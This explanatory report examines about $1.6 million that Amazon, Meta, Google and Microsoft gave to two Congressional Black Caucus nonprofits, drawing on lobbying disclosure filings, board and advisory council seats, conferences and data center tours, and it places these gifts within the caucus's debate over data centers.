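# Big Tech donations to Congressional Black Caucus groups and the caucus's data center debate

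## What Sludge reported and who the groups are

Since the start of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft have reported giving about $1.6 million to two nonprofits tied to the Congressional Black Caucus, an organization of Black members of the US Congress. Shaw (2026) added up the gifts in *Black Caucus Groups Take $1.6 Million From Big Tech*, published by the news site Sludge on 2 October. At the time, the caucus was trying to agree on a position on data centers, the large server buildings that run AI and other computing services.

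Most of the money, $1.27 million, went to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a charity that runs fellowships and a large annual conference. The other $350,000 went to the Congressional Black Caucus Institute, a smaller group that trains political candidates and holds a policy conference in Tunica, Mississippi. None of it went to the caucus itself, because House members may not take private money to run a caucus.

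Caucus members hoped to settle their position before the next Congress opens in January 2027. Shaw takes that timetable from people at the foundation's September conference who spoke to CNBC, so it is better read as an expectation than a formal deadline. Trujillo (2026), in *AI Technology, Infrastructure Dominate Environmental Discussions at ALC 55*, described environmental justice leaders at the conference calling for better regulation of AI infrastructure to keep energy bills from soaring in Black communities.

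### The caucus and its votes

A caucus like the Congressional Black Caucus is a voluntary group of lawmakers who share a cause or a constituency. Congress had 820 such groups in 2021–2022, up from five in 1971–1972, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023). The Black Caucus is one of the older ones. It began in 1971 with 13 members, according to Essence's *Congressional Black Caucus Hits Historic Milestone With 62 Members*. Caucuses hold meetings, hear outside speakers, work out strategy and push for bills. They have no legal existence apart from their members, and their positions bind nobody.

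Yvette Clarke of New York chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, and Troy Carter of Louisiana is its first vice chair, according to the caucus's *2026 Q1 Report* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is also a member.

The same document lists 62 members, the number Shaw used in October. The list includes 56 voting members of the House, four senators, and two delegates, from the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, who cannot vote on final passage of bills. David Scott of Georgia, one of the 56, died in April, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Newsroom*.

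All the caucus's members are Democrats, and their influence over a bill depends on how the House is divided. The House has 435 seats, so a bill needs 218 votes when everyone is present. If Democrats hold 220 seats, they can lose only two of their own votes on a party-line bill, so any three caucus members could defeat it. If they hold 250, they can lose 32, so three members could no longer block the bill, but a caucus of about 55 voting together still could. Democrats would need more than 270 seats to pass a bill without votes from either the caucus or Republicans.

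When Shaw wrote, Republicans held the House narrowly, and Democrats hoped to win both chambers in the November elections, which would give the caucus more say over legislation. A larger Democratic majority would make a common position more useful to the caucus, because a few scattered votes would rarely decide a bill.

Caucus members had some leverage in the minority too. Early in 2026 they unanimously backed a three-year extension of health insurance tax credits. Democrats forced a vote on it with a discharge petition, which lets a majority of House members bring a bill to the floor over the leadership's objections, and the measure passed with Republican support. Even four members can matter in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. The trade news site Broadband Breakfast reported that a data center bill stalled there before the midterms on a 57–43 vote.

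### The foundation, the institute and the political action committee

Four bodies use the Black Caucus name, and different rules govern each of them.

| Body | Legal form | Money it may take | May it support candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caucus | A group of lawmakers with no separate legal identity | No private money, goods or services | Not with official resources; members may endorse whom they like |
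| The foundation | Charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code | Gifts of any size, including from companies; donors can deduct them | No |
| The institute | Social welfare organization, under section 501(c)(4) | Gifts and fees of any size, including from companies; not deductible as charitable gifts | Yes, if this is not its main activity; it reported none in 2024 |
| The political action committee (CBC PAC) | Political committee under federal election law | Capped contributions from individuals and other committees; none from company treasuries | Yes, this is its purpose |

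The foundation is by far the largest of the groups. Charity Navigator's *Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, Inc* lists it as a 501(c)(3) organization founded in 1976. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Congressional Black Caucus Foundation Inc* show revenue of $31.3 million in 2024, up from $6.6 million in 2019. A little over half of the 2024 revenue came from contributions, and most of the rest came from programs and fundraising events.

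According to its website, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation offers fellowships, scholarships and internships for people starting out in public service, and publishes research on policies that affect Black Americans. Its best-known event is the Annual Legislative Conference, which in 2026 ran from 16 to 20 September at Washington's convention center. The conference is not a meeting of the legislature, and nothing decided there has official force. As a charity, the foundation may do only limited lobbying.

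The institute's full legal name is the Congressional Black Caucus Political Education and Leadership Institute. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists it as a section 501(c)(4) group, which may lobby without limit for causes that fit its purpose and may do some campaign work. The institute answered no when the form asked whether it had engaged in direct or indirect campaign activity for or against candidates. It does run a "boot camp" that teaches Black candidates and campaign workers how to run for office, but this counts as education on the form because the training does not support a particular candidate in a particular race.

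The institute took in just under $3 million in 2024, about a tenth of the foundation's revenue. The Tunica conference cost it $996,000 and brought in $807,000. Its Twenty First Century Council program cost $283,000 and brought in $1.95 million. The institute describes the council's work on the form as policy analysis and research.

The filings in ProPublica's *Congressional Black Caucus Political Education & Leadership Institute* show that the institute recorded nearly all its income as contributions in 2017 and 2018, but from 2019 to 2024 it recorded no contributions and listed nearly all its income as program revenue. A payment that a company discloses as a donation may therefore appear in the institute's accounts as a fee, which could complicate matching the two sets of records. The 2024 accounts predate the gifts that Shaw counted, so they don't show how the institute recorded those gifts.

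CBC PAC is separate from both nonprofits, and Ballotpedia's *Congressional Black Caucus* links to each of the three separately. A political action committee raises money to spend on elections. One that gives directly to candidates may not take money from a company's treasury, but it may accept up to $5,000 a year from each of the company's employees and from a committee the company sponsors. Shaw's $1.6 million includes no contributions to CBC PAC and is not campaign money.

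House ethics rules are meant to keep a caucus separate from outside groups like these. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows lawmakers to cooperate with a private foundation or institute that shares their caucus's aims, but public and private funds must stay entirely separate, and private funds may not pay for official work. The caucus and the outside group may not sponsor events or run any other activity together, and House employees may not use official time to help with the group's events.

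In one example from the manual, a trade association offers to "sponsor" a caucus by lending it staff and hosting weekly breakfasts on its behalf. The lawmakers must refuse, but the association may hold its own reception for them if it sends the invitations itself and nobody presents the event as the caucus's. The foundation's conference resembles that reception because the foundation is the host and caucus members come as speakers and guests.

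So a technology company cannot pay for the caucus's deliberations on data centers, but it can give to a nonprofit that invites the same lawmakers to discuss data centers on stage. The funds must be kept separate, but caucus members can still help run the nonprofits. Carter and several other members sit on the foundation's board with an Amazon executive, and Bennie Thompson of Mississippi chairs the institute.

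### Data centers and AI

A data center is a building or campus full of servers, with the power and cooling to run them day and night. Email, video and online banking have relied on data centers for years. AI has multiplied them because developers train a large model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, then need more chips to answer users' requests. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and an analysis in the energy news site Heatmap traced their links to the market for data center property and the debt behind it. Data Center World, a trade site, reported that Amazon's cloud business was planning a $12 billion expansion in Louisiana and that Elon Musk's company xAI had proposed a $659 million building near its existing cluster in Memphis. A data center's size is usually measured by the electricity it can draw, and the same site's Australian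 examples include a 61-megawatt center and a 155-megawatt campus.

This demand for electricity brought data centers to Congress's attention. Mintz's *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that four expert witnesses at a House hearing in March 2025 attributed the growth in US power demand partly to AI. Members of both parties asked about it but gave no sign that they were planning a particular bill. By September 2026, however, the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover the cost of the power they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The caucus was therefore choosing its position during an active legislative fight, and companies on one side of that fight had been giving to the two nonprofits since at least the start of 2025.

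### The evidence behind the report, and the response to it

Sludge is a small investigative site that covers money in politics and asks its readers for donations and subscriptions. Most of Shaw's evidence is public. The dollar figures come from lobbying contribution reports (LD-203s), on which US lobbyists and their employers disclose political contributions and certain payments connected with officials. Shaw used the foundation's website to identify the company representatives who advise it. C-SPAN filmed Carter on stage at a conference with Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick. For the caucus's private deliberations, Shaw relied on what attendees told CNBC.

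Neither the foundation nor the institute responded to Sludge's requests for comment. The press does not appear to have published any later response from them, the four companies or the lawmakers. It is still unclear what the companies received in return for their payments (a sponsor's place at a conference, for instance) and whether they attached any conditions.

The word "as" in Shaw's headline links the gifts to the debate by timing. In his account of the donations, the boards and the conferences, he does not allege that anyone broke a law or that a lawmaker traded a vote or a position for a gift. He documents money and access, meaning the chance to meet lawmakers or their aides and make a case to them. Influence would mean that lawmakers said, proposed or voted for something they otherwise would not have. Establishing that would require knowing where caucus members stood before the gifts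 and why they moved, if they did.

Terri Sewell of Alabama chairs the board of the foundation, which received most of the money, but she also co-sponsors a bill that would halt new data center construction until Congress enacts safeguards. Her record is hard to reconcile with the simple suspicion that the donations buy members' support for data centers.

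## How the $1.6 million was counted

A charity like the foundation does not have to name its donors publicly, so most of the gifts would probably have stayed private without the companies' lobbying contribution reports (LD-203s). Shaw's total would not include any gifts missing from those forms.

### The lobbying contribution report

Since the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, paid lobbyists have had to register with Congress and report what they work on. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which became law on 14 September 2007, required them to report their gifts as well, and the first of these reports covered January to June 2008. The rules are in the chapter of federal law on lobbying, *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021).

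Organizations that have to register because they employ lobbyists must file contribution reports twice a year, within 30 days of the end of June and the end of December. Each of their lobbyists must file a separate report on the same schedule. A lobbyist, for this purpose, is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Spending on lobbying goes on a different, quarterly report.

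Filers must list campaign contributions once they reach $200 to one recipient in the half-year. For payments connected with officials, the statute sets no minimum. It covers four kinds:

- "the cost of an event to honor or recognize" an official;
- gifts to a body named for an official, or to anyone "in recognition of such official";
- gifts to a body "established, financed, maintained, or controlled by" an official, or to one that an official has designated;
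- the costs of "a meeting, retreat, conference, or other similar event" that officials hold, or that others hold in their name.

The officials in question include members of Congress, their aides, caucus staff, the president and senior members of the executive branch.

These categories include money that campaign finance law does not cover, such as a company's payment for a gala in a lawmaker's honor. The *Tag Archive* of the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group that is no longer active, describes four large military contractors that each paid $100,000 or more to sponsor a charity gala honoring Ike Skelton, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Some of their top executives sat at Skelton's table.

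A gift to a caucus nonprofit best fits the third category because caucus members chair the boards of both nonprofits. It is less certain whether lawmakers legally "control" the foundation. ProPublica's summary of the foundation's 2024 tax return lists 19 directors, five of whom were members of Congress at the time.

House and Senate officials give advice on such questions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*, revised in February 2025. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington quotes the relevant passage in *White House ballroom donations should be disclosed on lobbying disclosure reports*. Under the guidance, a non-voting board member does not control an organization, but a payment counts if an official directs it to a group on whose board the official sits. A company that gives after a lawmaker's "mere statement of support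 or solicitation" does not necessarily have to report the gift.

That leaves filers some room for judgment, and they use it differently. CREW argued that at least 23 reported donors to President Trump's White House ballroom should have listed their gifts for the second half of 2025, and found that only one had. Campaign for Accountability's *Watchdog Calls on Congress to Clarify Lobbying Disclosure Rules* (2026) names Meta among the companies that gave to groups tied to Trump without reporting it. Both organizations want the law read broadly, and the companies may have read it more narrowly. Still, the dispute is a reason to treat any total from these forms as a minimum.

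Knowingly breaking the disclosure law carries a civil fine of up to $200,000, and doing so "knowingly and corruptly" carries up to five years in prison. But punishment is rare and mostly limited to chronic offenders, according to CREW. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the system for Congress, counted 12,391 referrals to the Justice Department for failure to file between 2016 and 2025 (*2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, 2026).

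In an April 2025 audit, GAO estimated that 95 percent of contribution reports included all the political contributions they should have. Auditors can check those reports against campaign committees' own public filings of what they receive, but most gifts to charities have no such second record.

### Eighteen months of filings

Shaw's count "since the start of 2025" covers only the 18 months to the end of June 2026, because companies that filed on time had submitted three half-yearly reports by 2 October 2026.

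Both groups held their 2026 conferences after that, in August and September, so the total excludes any sponsorship money the companies paid in those months. That money will appear in the reports for the second half of 2026, which are due on 1 February 2027. By then, the new Congress will have opened, and the caucus will have chosen its position on data centers if it keeps to the timetable its members described.

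Companies can also correct old filings, so the total for the same 18 months could still change a little. The public database, U.S. Congress' *Search LD-203 Reports*, lists amended reports as separate entries.

### The breakdown

The donations counted were $760,000 from Amazon, $500,000 from Meta, $300,000 from Google and $60,000 from Microsoft. They total $1.62 million, which matches the foundation's $1.27 million plus the institute's $350,000.

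Shaw gives the split between the two groups only for Meta, which gave $250,000 to each. The other three companies together gave the remaining $1.02 million to the foundation and the remaining $100,000 to the institute. None of the three can have given the institute more than $100,000, which limits the possible values in the rest of the table.

| Company | Total | To the foundation | To the institute |
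|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $760,000 | $660,000 to $760,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Meta | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Google | $300,000 | $200,000 to $300,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Microsoft | $60,000 | Up to $60,000 | Up to $60,000 |
| All four | $1,620,000 | $1,270,000 | $350,000 |

"Big Tech" is a slightly misleading label for either set of donations, because Amazon alone supplied more than half of what the foundation received from the four companies, and Meta supplied about 70 percent of what the institute received. Without Microsoft's donations, the total would still round to $1.6 million.

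Amazon also publishes a yearly list of groups that receive $10,000 or more from its public policy office. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists the foundation, without an amount, but not the institute. If Amazon gave the institute anything substantial, it probably did so in the first half of 2026 or through another office.

### Checking the count against Meta's filing

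Meta's report for the second half of 2025, signed on 30 January 2026, lists one payment of $250,000 to the foundation, dated 25 December 2025. That is the full amount Shaw attributes to Meta for the foundation, so Meta must have reported no other gift to it in the 18 months. The report lists nothing for the institute, so Meta's other $250,000 must date from the first half of 2025 or the first half of 2026.

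This one entry confirms about 15 percent of the $1.62 million. Shaw publishes totals, not individual entries, so checking the rest means searching the database company by company.

The entry gives much less detail about what the money was for. The database sorts payments into five types: campaign contributions, honorary expenses, meeting expenses, gifts to presidential libraries and gifts to inaugural committees. It has no category for galas, scholarship funds or conference sponsorships. Meta put its gift to the foundation under honorary expenses, named the foundation as the honoree and added no comment.

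Meta used the "meeting expenses" type in the same report for $32,500 to the Congressional Institute, which weakly suggests that it didn't think of the $250,000 as paying for the September conference. But a filer could reasonably enter a sponsorship either way, and companies often make charitable gifts of every kind in late December. The filing doesn't show whether Meta bought a sponsor's package, paid for fellowships or gave the foundation unrestricted money.

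Apart from campaign contributions, Meta listed 15 payments worth about $1.01 million in the half-year. The foundation received a quarter of that. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute, the equivalent nonprofit for Hispanic lawmakers, received another quarter, in two payments on 22 November of $210,000 and $40,000. The other recipients each received much less. The largest payment to any of them was $106,500 to the Gold House Foundation, with Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey as honoree.

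### What the count leaves out

Shaw's total covers only four companies, a narrow definition of the industry with a stake in data centers. Utilities sell the centers their electricity, and the total includes nothing from Exelon, Entergy or DTE Energy, although Shaw reports that executives from all three spoke at the groups' conferences. It also leaves out OpenAI, Oracle and other companies that build AI systems or rent out the computing power for them.

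*Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*, by Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, reviews lobbying disclosures for the last quarter of 2025. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, spent $2.33 million on lobbying that quarter, partly on data centers. Oracle spent more than $2 million, OpenAI more than $1 million and an Exelon subsidiary $460,000. The disclosures don't show that any of them gave to the caucus's nonprofits, but they do show that a count limited to four technology companies could miss a good deal of money.

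Gifts from a company's charitable foundation are another gap. The Sunlight Foundation found that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had both given to a Florida nonprofit with Representative Corrine Brown on its board. Only JPMorgan reported its gift. Bank of America didn't have to, because its money came from the bank's charitable foundation, and the law applies to organizations that lobby. A technology company could support the caucus's nonprofits in the same way without listing the gifts on its LD-203.

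Google's corporate structure raises a similar question. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report*, Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services, in early 2020 and reasoned that the parent company no longer had to register. The duty to report gifts comes with registration, so an unregistered part of the business might not have to report its gifts. There is no sign that Google omitted gifts to these two groups for that reason, and it did report $300,000.

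The count may also miss small purchases. In 2008 the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance Reverses Course!* that congressional officials had dropped their earlier advice that a company had to disclose paying for a ticket to a lunch honoring an official. If the later advice still applies, a company that only buys a table at the foundation's gala may have nothing to report.

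The count also excludes campaign contributions and executives' personal donations. Meta's political action committee gave $19,500 to the campaigns of eight caucus members in the second half of 2025, not counting entries that cancel out. The recipients included Clarke, who chairs the caucus, and Carter and Steven Horsford of Nevada, who both sit on the foundation's board. Meta's single gift to the foundation was about 13 times as large as these contributions combined.

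### Is $1.6 million a lot?

Over the 18 months, the gifts averaged about $1.08 million a year, with roughly $847,000 going to the foundation and $233,000 to the institute. Annual rates are the fairest basis for comparison because tax returns and most lobbying totals cover single years.

InfluenceWatch's *Congressional Black Caucus Institute* reports that the institute's revenue fell from $3.31 million in 2023 to $2.91 million in 2024. Amazon says it spent $17.73 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Public Citizen's *Banquet of Greed* puts Meta's lobbying spending at $102.7 million from 2021 to 2025, an average of about $20.5 million a year.

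| Compared with | Size | Companies' gifts at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's revenue, 2024 | $31.3 million | 2.7% |
| Foundation's contributions, 2024 | $16.2 million | 5.2% |
| Foundation's revenue, 2019 | $6.6 million | 12.8% |
| Institute's revenue, 2024 | $2.9 million | 8.0% |
| Amazon's federal lobbying, 2025 | $17.7 million | 2.9% (Amazon's gifts only) |
| Meta's lobbying, yearly average | $20.5 million | 1.6% (Meta's gifts only) |

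The foundation could do without this money. In 2024 it took in $8.4 million more than it spent, about ten times what the four companies gave it per year afterward. It has probably become less dependent on any one group of donors as it has grown, since the same gifts would have made up an eighth of its revenue in 2019. If its revenue has risen since 2024, the gifts now make up a smaller share of it than they would have that year.

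The institute's 2024 surplus was about $241,000, almost the same as what the four companies give it each year. Losing those gifts, most of which come from Meta, could leave it only breaking even. If the donations give anyone leverage over one of the groups, it is more likely to be the institute, the smaller of the two, even though the foundation received more than three times as much.

At a yearly rate, the four companies' gifts come to less than 3 percent of what Amazon and Meta alone spend on lobbying. But that lobbying covers every issue the companies care about, from taxes and privacy to Amazon's drones and satellites, and is spread across 535 members of Congress and the executive branch, while the gifts went to two organizations tied to a single caucus of 62. The amounts also don't show how useful the spending was. An hour on stage with a lawmaker could be worth more to a company than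 several reports from a lobbying firm, or it could be worth nothing. Researchers have studied why companies give to charities linked to politicians, a question that comparing budgets can't answer.

Gifts to other caucuses' nonprofits are a better test of whether the companies singled out the Black Caucus, and on the available figures they didn't. Meta gave $250,000 each to the foundation and its Hispanic counterpart within five weeks. Its filing for that half-year lists nothing for the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies, the closest Asian American equivalent, but does list $50,000 to National ACE, an Asian American chamber of commerce, with Representative Grace Meng of New York as honoree.

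Amazon's 2025 list includes the Black, Hispanic and Asian American organizations, along with nonprofits tied to Black lawmakers' caucuses in several states, such as Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists the Asian American institute among the groups that receive the most from its US policy team. This looks like a routine program of giving to groups around elected officials, though Amazon writes that it expects its support for such groups to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests."

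A comparison with earlier years would help show whether the timing of the gifts matters. If the four companies also gave the two groups about $1 million a year in 2022 and 2023, the gifts have little to do with the caucus's present debate. A jump in 2025, as data centers became a political problem, would deserve more attention. Shaw gives no total for the years before 2025. The public database goes back to 2008, and anyone can search it by recipient name, so a reporter could make the comparison without the companies' help.

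Existing records suggest an older relationship, at least for Amazon. LaDavia Drane, the Amazon executive on the foundation's board, was already a director in 2022, according to tax returns collected by ProPublica. The foundation received $16.2 million in total contributions in both 2022 and 2024, but that figure combines all donors, so the technology companies' share could have risen or fallen.

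## How companies and utilities meet caucus members through the groups

Drane's seat on the foundation's board is one of several ways companies with a stake in data centers can meet caucus members. This table lists the channels Shaw identified and some of the companies that use them.

| Channel | What it offers | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's board | Shared work with five caucus members on running a charity | Amazon, Exelon |
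| The foundation's Corporate Advisory Council | A formal role advising that board | Meta, Google, Amazon, Entergy, Dell, Cisco, the Edison Electric Institute and many companies outside technology and energy |
| The institute's conference in Tunica | A place on a panel, and three days at a resort with lawmakers | DTE Energy |
| The foundation's conference in Washington | A place on stage, and receptions with lawmakers | Meta, Microsoft, Exelon, Entergy |
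| A data center tour | Time with the aides who brief lawmakers | The Progressive Policy Institute, which Google, Meta and Amazon have funded |

Microsoft gave the two groups far less than the other three technology companies and has no listed representative on the council, but its executives spoke at the Washington conference. The $1.6 million includes any 2026 conference sponsorships that the companies reported paying by the end of June, but not later payments. Shaw's totals don't separate sponsorships from other gifts, so they can't show whether companies paid for their speaking slots.

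### The foundation's board

Sewell chairs the board, which also includes Carter, Horsford, Robin Kelly of Illinois and Glenn Ivey of Maryland. The company executives on it include Drane and Exelon's Colette Honorable. Exelon's utilities serve the Chicago area and much of Maryland, so Kelly and Ivey represent some of its customers.

As directors, Drane and Honorable share responsibility for the foundation's budget, its choice of chief executive and its conduct. The foundation does not set the caucus's position on data centers, so the two have no vote on it.

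The main benefit to the directors' companies is probably that lawmakers get to know the directors. A lobbyist usually has to ask a lawmaker's office for an appointment, while a director meets the same lawmaker as a colleague. That can make it easier to call the lawmaker later, even if nobody mentions data centers at a board meeting.

Other companies share this advantage with Amazon and Exelon. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2024) announced five new directors that May, all for three-year terms, including executives from Johnson & Johnson, Coca-Cola and Accenture. The Johnson & Johnson director, Courtney Billington, runs the company's Washington office and its government affairs work across North America. It is evidently normal for this board to include people whose job is dealing with Congress, whatever their industry.

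Thompson, the top Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, chairs the institute's board. Jim Clyburn of South Carolina, who used to round up the party's votes as House majority whip, is co-chair.

### The Corporate Advisory Council

The council has no vote in running the foundation. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Corporate Advisory Council*, the council's members advise the board on policy, special initiatives and leadership development. The foundation doesn't define "policy" there, so it could mean the foundation's own research and conference topics or legislation that caucus members are considering. Even advice on research and conference topics would matter to a technology company, because those topics affect what lawmakers and their guests discuss each September.

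Seven of the council's 38 listed members work for the technology companies, the utility and the trade association in the table. The chair, John Mason, is from the tobacco company Altria, and another member is from Reynolds, also a tobacco company. The rest include people from Wells Fargo, Visa, Ford, FedEx, Occidental Petroleum, two railroads and two drug makers.

Given that mix, the foundation probably didn't set up the council with data centers in mind. The council looks more like a standing arrangement for large companies that want a relationship with the foundation, including technology companies and utilities. The seven may still have disproportionate influence when data centers come up, since a railroad or a bank has less reason to speak about them.

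Several council members work for law, lobbying or public affairs firms, such as Akin Gump and the Daschle Group, and the foundation does not name those firms' clients. A company could therefore have a lobbying firm on the council without being listed itself. Some of the list's entries may also be out of date, since one still uses the name ViacomCBS, which the company dropped in 2022.

The foundation directs questions about the council to its vice president for resource development, the usual nonprofit term for fundraising. The same department sells conference sponsorships. This suggests that the foundation uses the council partly to maintain relationships with donors, though it describes council members as donating their time and expertise and does not mention a minimum gift.

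New members serve three-year terms, like the directors. The two who joined in May 2024 were Alveda Williams, chief inclusion officer at the chemical company Dow, and Patrick Edmond, a federal affairs director at the railroad CSX. Edmond had spent ten years as a congressional aide, including for Carrie Meek and Stephanie Tubbs Jones, who both belonged to the caucus. The council may give someone with that background little access they didn't already have.

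### The Tunica conference

The Congressional Black Caucus Institute held its 2026 policy conference from 6 to 8 August at the Gold Strike casino in Tunica Resorts, Mississippi. The institute's *Mississippi Policy Conference 2026* listed advance registration at $550, which covered the policy forums, two lunches, a welcome reception and three nights of entertainment. It labeled this price "Non-Corporate," so companies presumably attend on other terms.

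Joi Harris, chief executive of the Michigan utility DTE Energy, spoke there on a panel about AI. DTE has 2.3 million electricity customers, according to Fortune's *Joi Harris*. Utilities have a direct interest in data centers because large new customers increase sales and often require more equipment, on which regulators let the utility earn a return.

A conference for Black political leaders might well have invited Harris even if DTE had no interest in data centers. When she took over the company in September 2025, after 30 years there, she became one of only two Black women running Fortune 500 companies.

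The policy sessions at the previous year's conference, in August 2025, covered farming, immigration, tariffs, the courts, historically Black colleges and the Trump administration's agenda. None was about data centers or AI, and no executive from the four technology companies or from an electric utility was on a panel. The full program is public because Representative Emanuel Cleaver of Missouri submitted it with his travel paperwork, which the Clerk of the House published as *Post Travel Forms for Congressman Cleaver for travel to Tunica, MS* (2025).

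The closest was a session called "Resilient Cities, Powered by Waste," about turning garbage into energy. Its panelists were:

- Carter, as the caucus member;
- Tequila Smith, chief sustainability officer of Reworld, a waste company that generates electricity by burning trash;
- Abré Conner, who directs the NAACP's Center for Environmental and Climate Justice;
- Lemia Jenkins, chief of staff at the Mississippi commission that regulates utilities;
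- Charles Finkley Jr., an economic development official for Tunica County.

This gives a good idea of what a company gets from a place on a panel. The session's title and description presented Reworld's line of business as a solution, which is a favorable start for any company. Smith also made her case in front of a member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and a senior aide to a state regulator. But the audience could also hear from the panelist beside her, a civil rights lawyer whose job is to challenge pollution in Black neighborhoods.

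The institute's program went from a waste panel in 2025 to an AI panel with a utility executive in 2026. Companies may have pressed for the AI panel, or the institute may have chosen the subject because data centers had become a major political issue. Two programs aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

The 2025 Tunica program lists 13 members of Congress as speakers, about a fifth of the caucus, including Clarke, Jeffries, Thompson and Clyburn. The caucus's executive director, Vincent Evans, moderated a session.

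Much of the schedule was social, including a James E. Clyburn golf tournament, a Bennie G. Thompson clay shooting contest, a cigar and whisky lounge, two concerts and a poolside party with fireworks. The golf began half an hour before Friday's first panel. A company representative would probably have had a better chance of a long conversation with a lawmaker on the golf course than in the conference theater, but the program doesn't show who played.

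### The Washington conference

The foundation's conference is much larger. Green and Anderson (2026) reported in *Young Leaders Talk Value of CBCF 55th Annual Legislative Conference* that nearly 60 House members and several senators would take part, which is close to the entire caucus.

The event centers on more than 100 policy forums, and caucus members are honorary co-hosts of many of them, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Annual Legislative Conference Frequently Asked Questions*. Ivey and Alma Adams of North Carolina were the honorary co-chairs in 2026. A standard ticket cost $375, or $250 for early buyers, so an activist or a small business owner could attend the same forums as a Meta executive. Seats at the awards dinner were sold separately for $750 or $1,000.

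Meta's president and vice chairman, Dina Powell McCormick, appeared on stage with Carter. Shaw reports that Meta and Microsoft executives promoted the economic benefits of data centers at the conference, while executives from Exelon, Entergy and other utilities discussed energy costs and quality of life. Those are the subjects residents complain about most often. The speakers' claims about jobs and bills need to be checked against what has happened in places with data centers.

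Sharing a stage with Carter is especially useful to Meta because he is first vice chair of the caucus, a director of the foundation and a member of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation on electricity and technology. He also represents New Orleans, where Entergy supplies the power.

The appearance was also public, so anyone can check the C-SPAN recording to see what Powell McCormick claimed and how Carter answered. Being seen in a friendly conversation with a caucus leader can help a company because it may reassure other lawmakers and the public, even if Carter learns nothing new.

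Critics of data centers also spoke at the conference, including the environmental justice leaders in Trujillo's report, and AI was the main topic of the environmental sessions. Shaw cites a CNBC report that alarm about AI data centers dominated the whole week. If the companies aimed to keep discussion of data centers favorable, they did not succeed.

Besides stage time, the schedule in the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *55th Annual Legislative Conference* included a corporate lounge bearing Verizon's name and a two-hour reception for the Corporate Advisory Council on Friday afternoon. An invitation-only reception with the foundation's chair and board followed immediately. The caucus chair's leadership reception, also by invitation, took place on Thursday evening at the National Portrait Gallery.

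The difference in access between a company and an ordinary ticket holder is likely to be greatest at these smaller gatherings. A resident who opposes a data center could buy a ticket and ask a question at a forum, but would need an invitation to spend an evening with the board. Environmental and civil rights groups may have received invitations too. The foundation hasn't published the guest lists, so the two sides' access can't be compared.

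The conference is the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's largest initiative and also funds its leadership programs and policy research, according to the foundation. The foundation therefore has a financial reason to keep the event's sponsors satisfied, regardless of any lawmaker's views, and that may affect whom it invites to speak. Sponsors' money also supports fellowships and research that many people would consider worthwhile.

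### The data center tour

Between the August and September conferences, caucus members sent aides on a data center tour organized by the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party. Google, Meta and Amazon have given money to the institute, which has long argued that large technology companies' investment is good for the American economy.

The companies' support for the think tank is separate from the $1.6 million. General funding also differs from paying for a particular trip, because a company can support a think tank for years without choosing whom the think tank takes on tours or what its staff tell participants.

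Aides are worth a company's attention because lawmakers rely on them. A House member's small staff must cover every subject before Congress, so an aide who has been inside a data center may become the office's expert on the subject and write the memo the member reads before a caucus meeting.

A data center visit can show an aide how much cooling equipment a building needs or how few people work there once construction ends. It is less useful for learning who pays for new power lines or what the neighbors think of the noise. Unless the organizer includes these topics, the aide would have to learn about them from residents, regulators or utility filings.

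Technology companies also use such trips to meet people outside the Black Caucus. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, and the companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

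Sludge (2026) found a similar pattern at the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded by two Democratic fundraising consultants, whose backers include Google and Amazon. Over a year, the group flew aides to technology companies, where policy executives briefed them. It calls the trips educational. By comparison, one data center tour for caucus aides looks like a small example of a common practice.

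### House rules on outside boards and paid travel

House rules allow lawmakers to sit on a nonprofit's board if they are unpaid and list the position in their yearly financial disclosure. They don't have to recuse themselves from bills that affect the nonprofit's donors. The House expects members to abstain from a vote when they have a direct personal or financial interest in it. An unpaid board seat beside an Amazon executive does not create such an interest, so Carter can serve with Drane and still vote on data center bills.

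House rules separate a caucus from outside groups more strictly than the public may realize. In 2023, Alabama Political Reporter's *Sewell to welcome Congressional Black Caucus Institute to Birmingham* described the institute as the caucus's "educational and research arm." Under House rules, the institute is not part of the caucus, but a guest could easily miss the distinction at an institute event where caucus members are the chair, co-chair and speakers.

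Public records document travel better than board service. The House Ethics Committee must approve a privately paid trip before a lawmaker or aide may accept it. The forms in another Clerk of the House filing for the 2025 Tunica conference describe the approval process.

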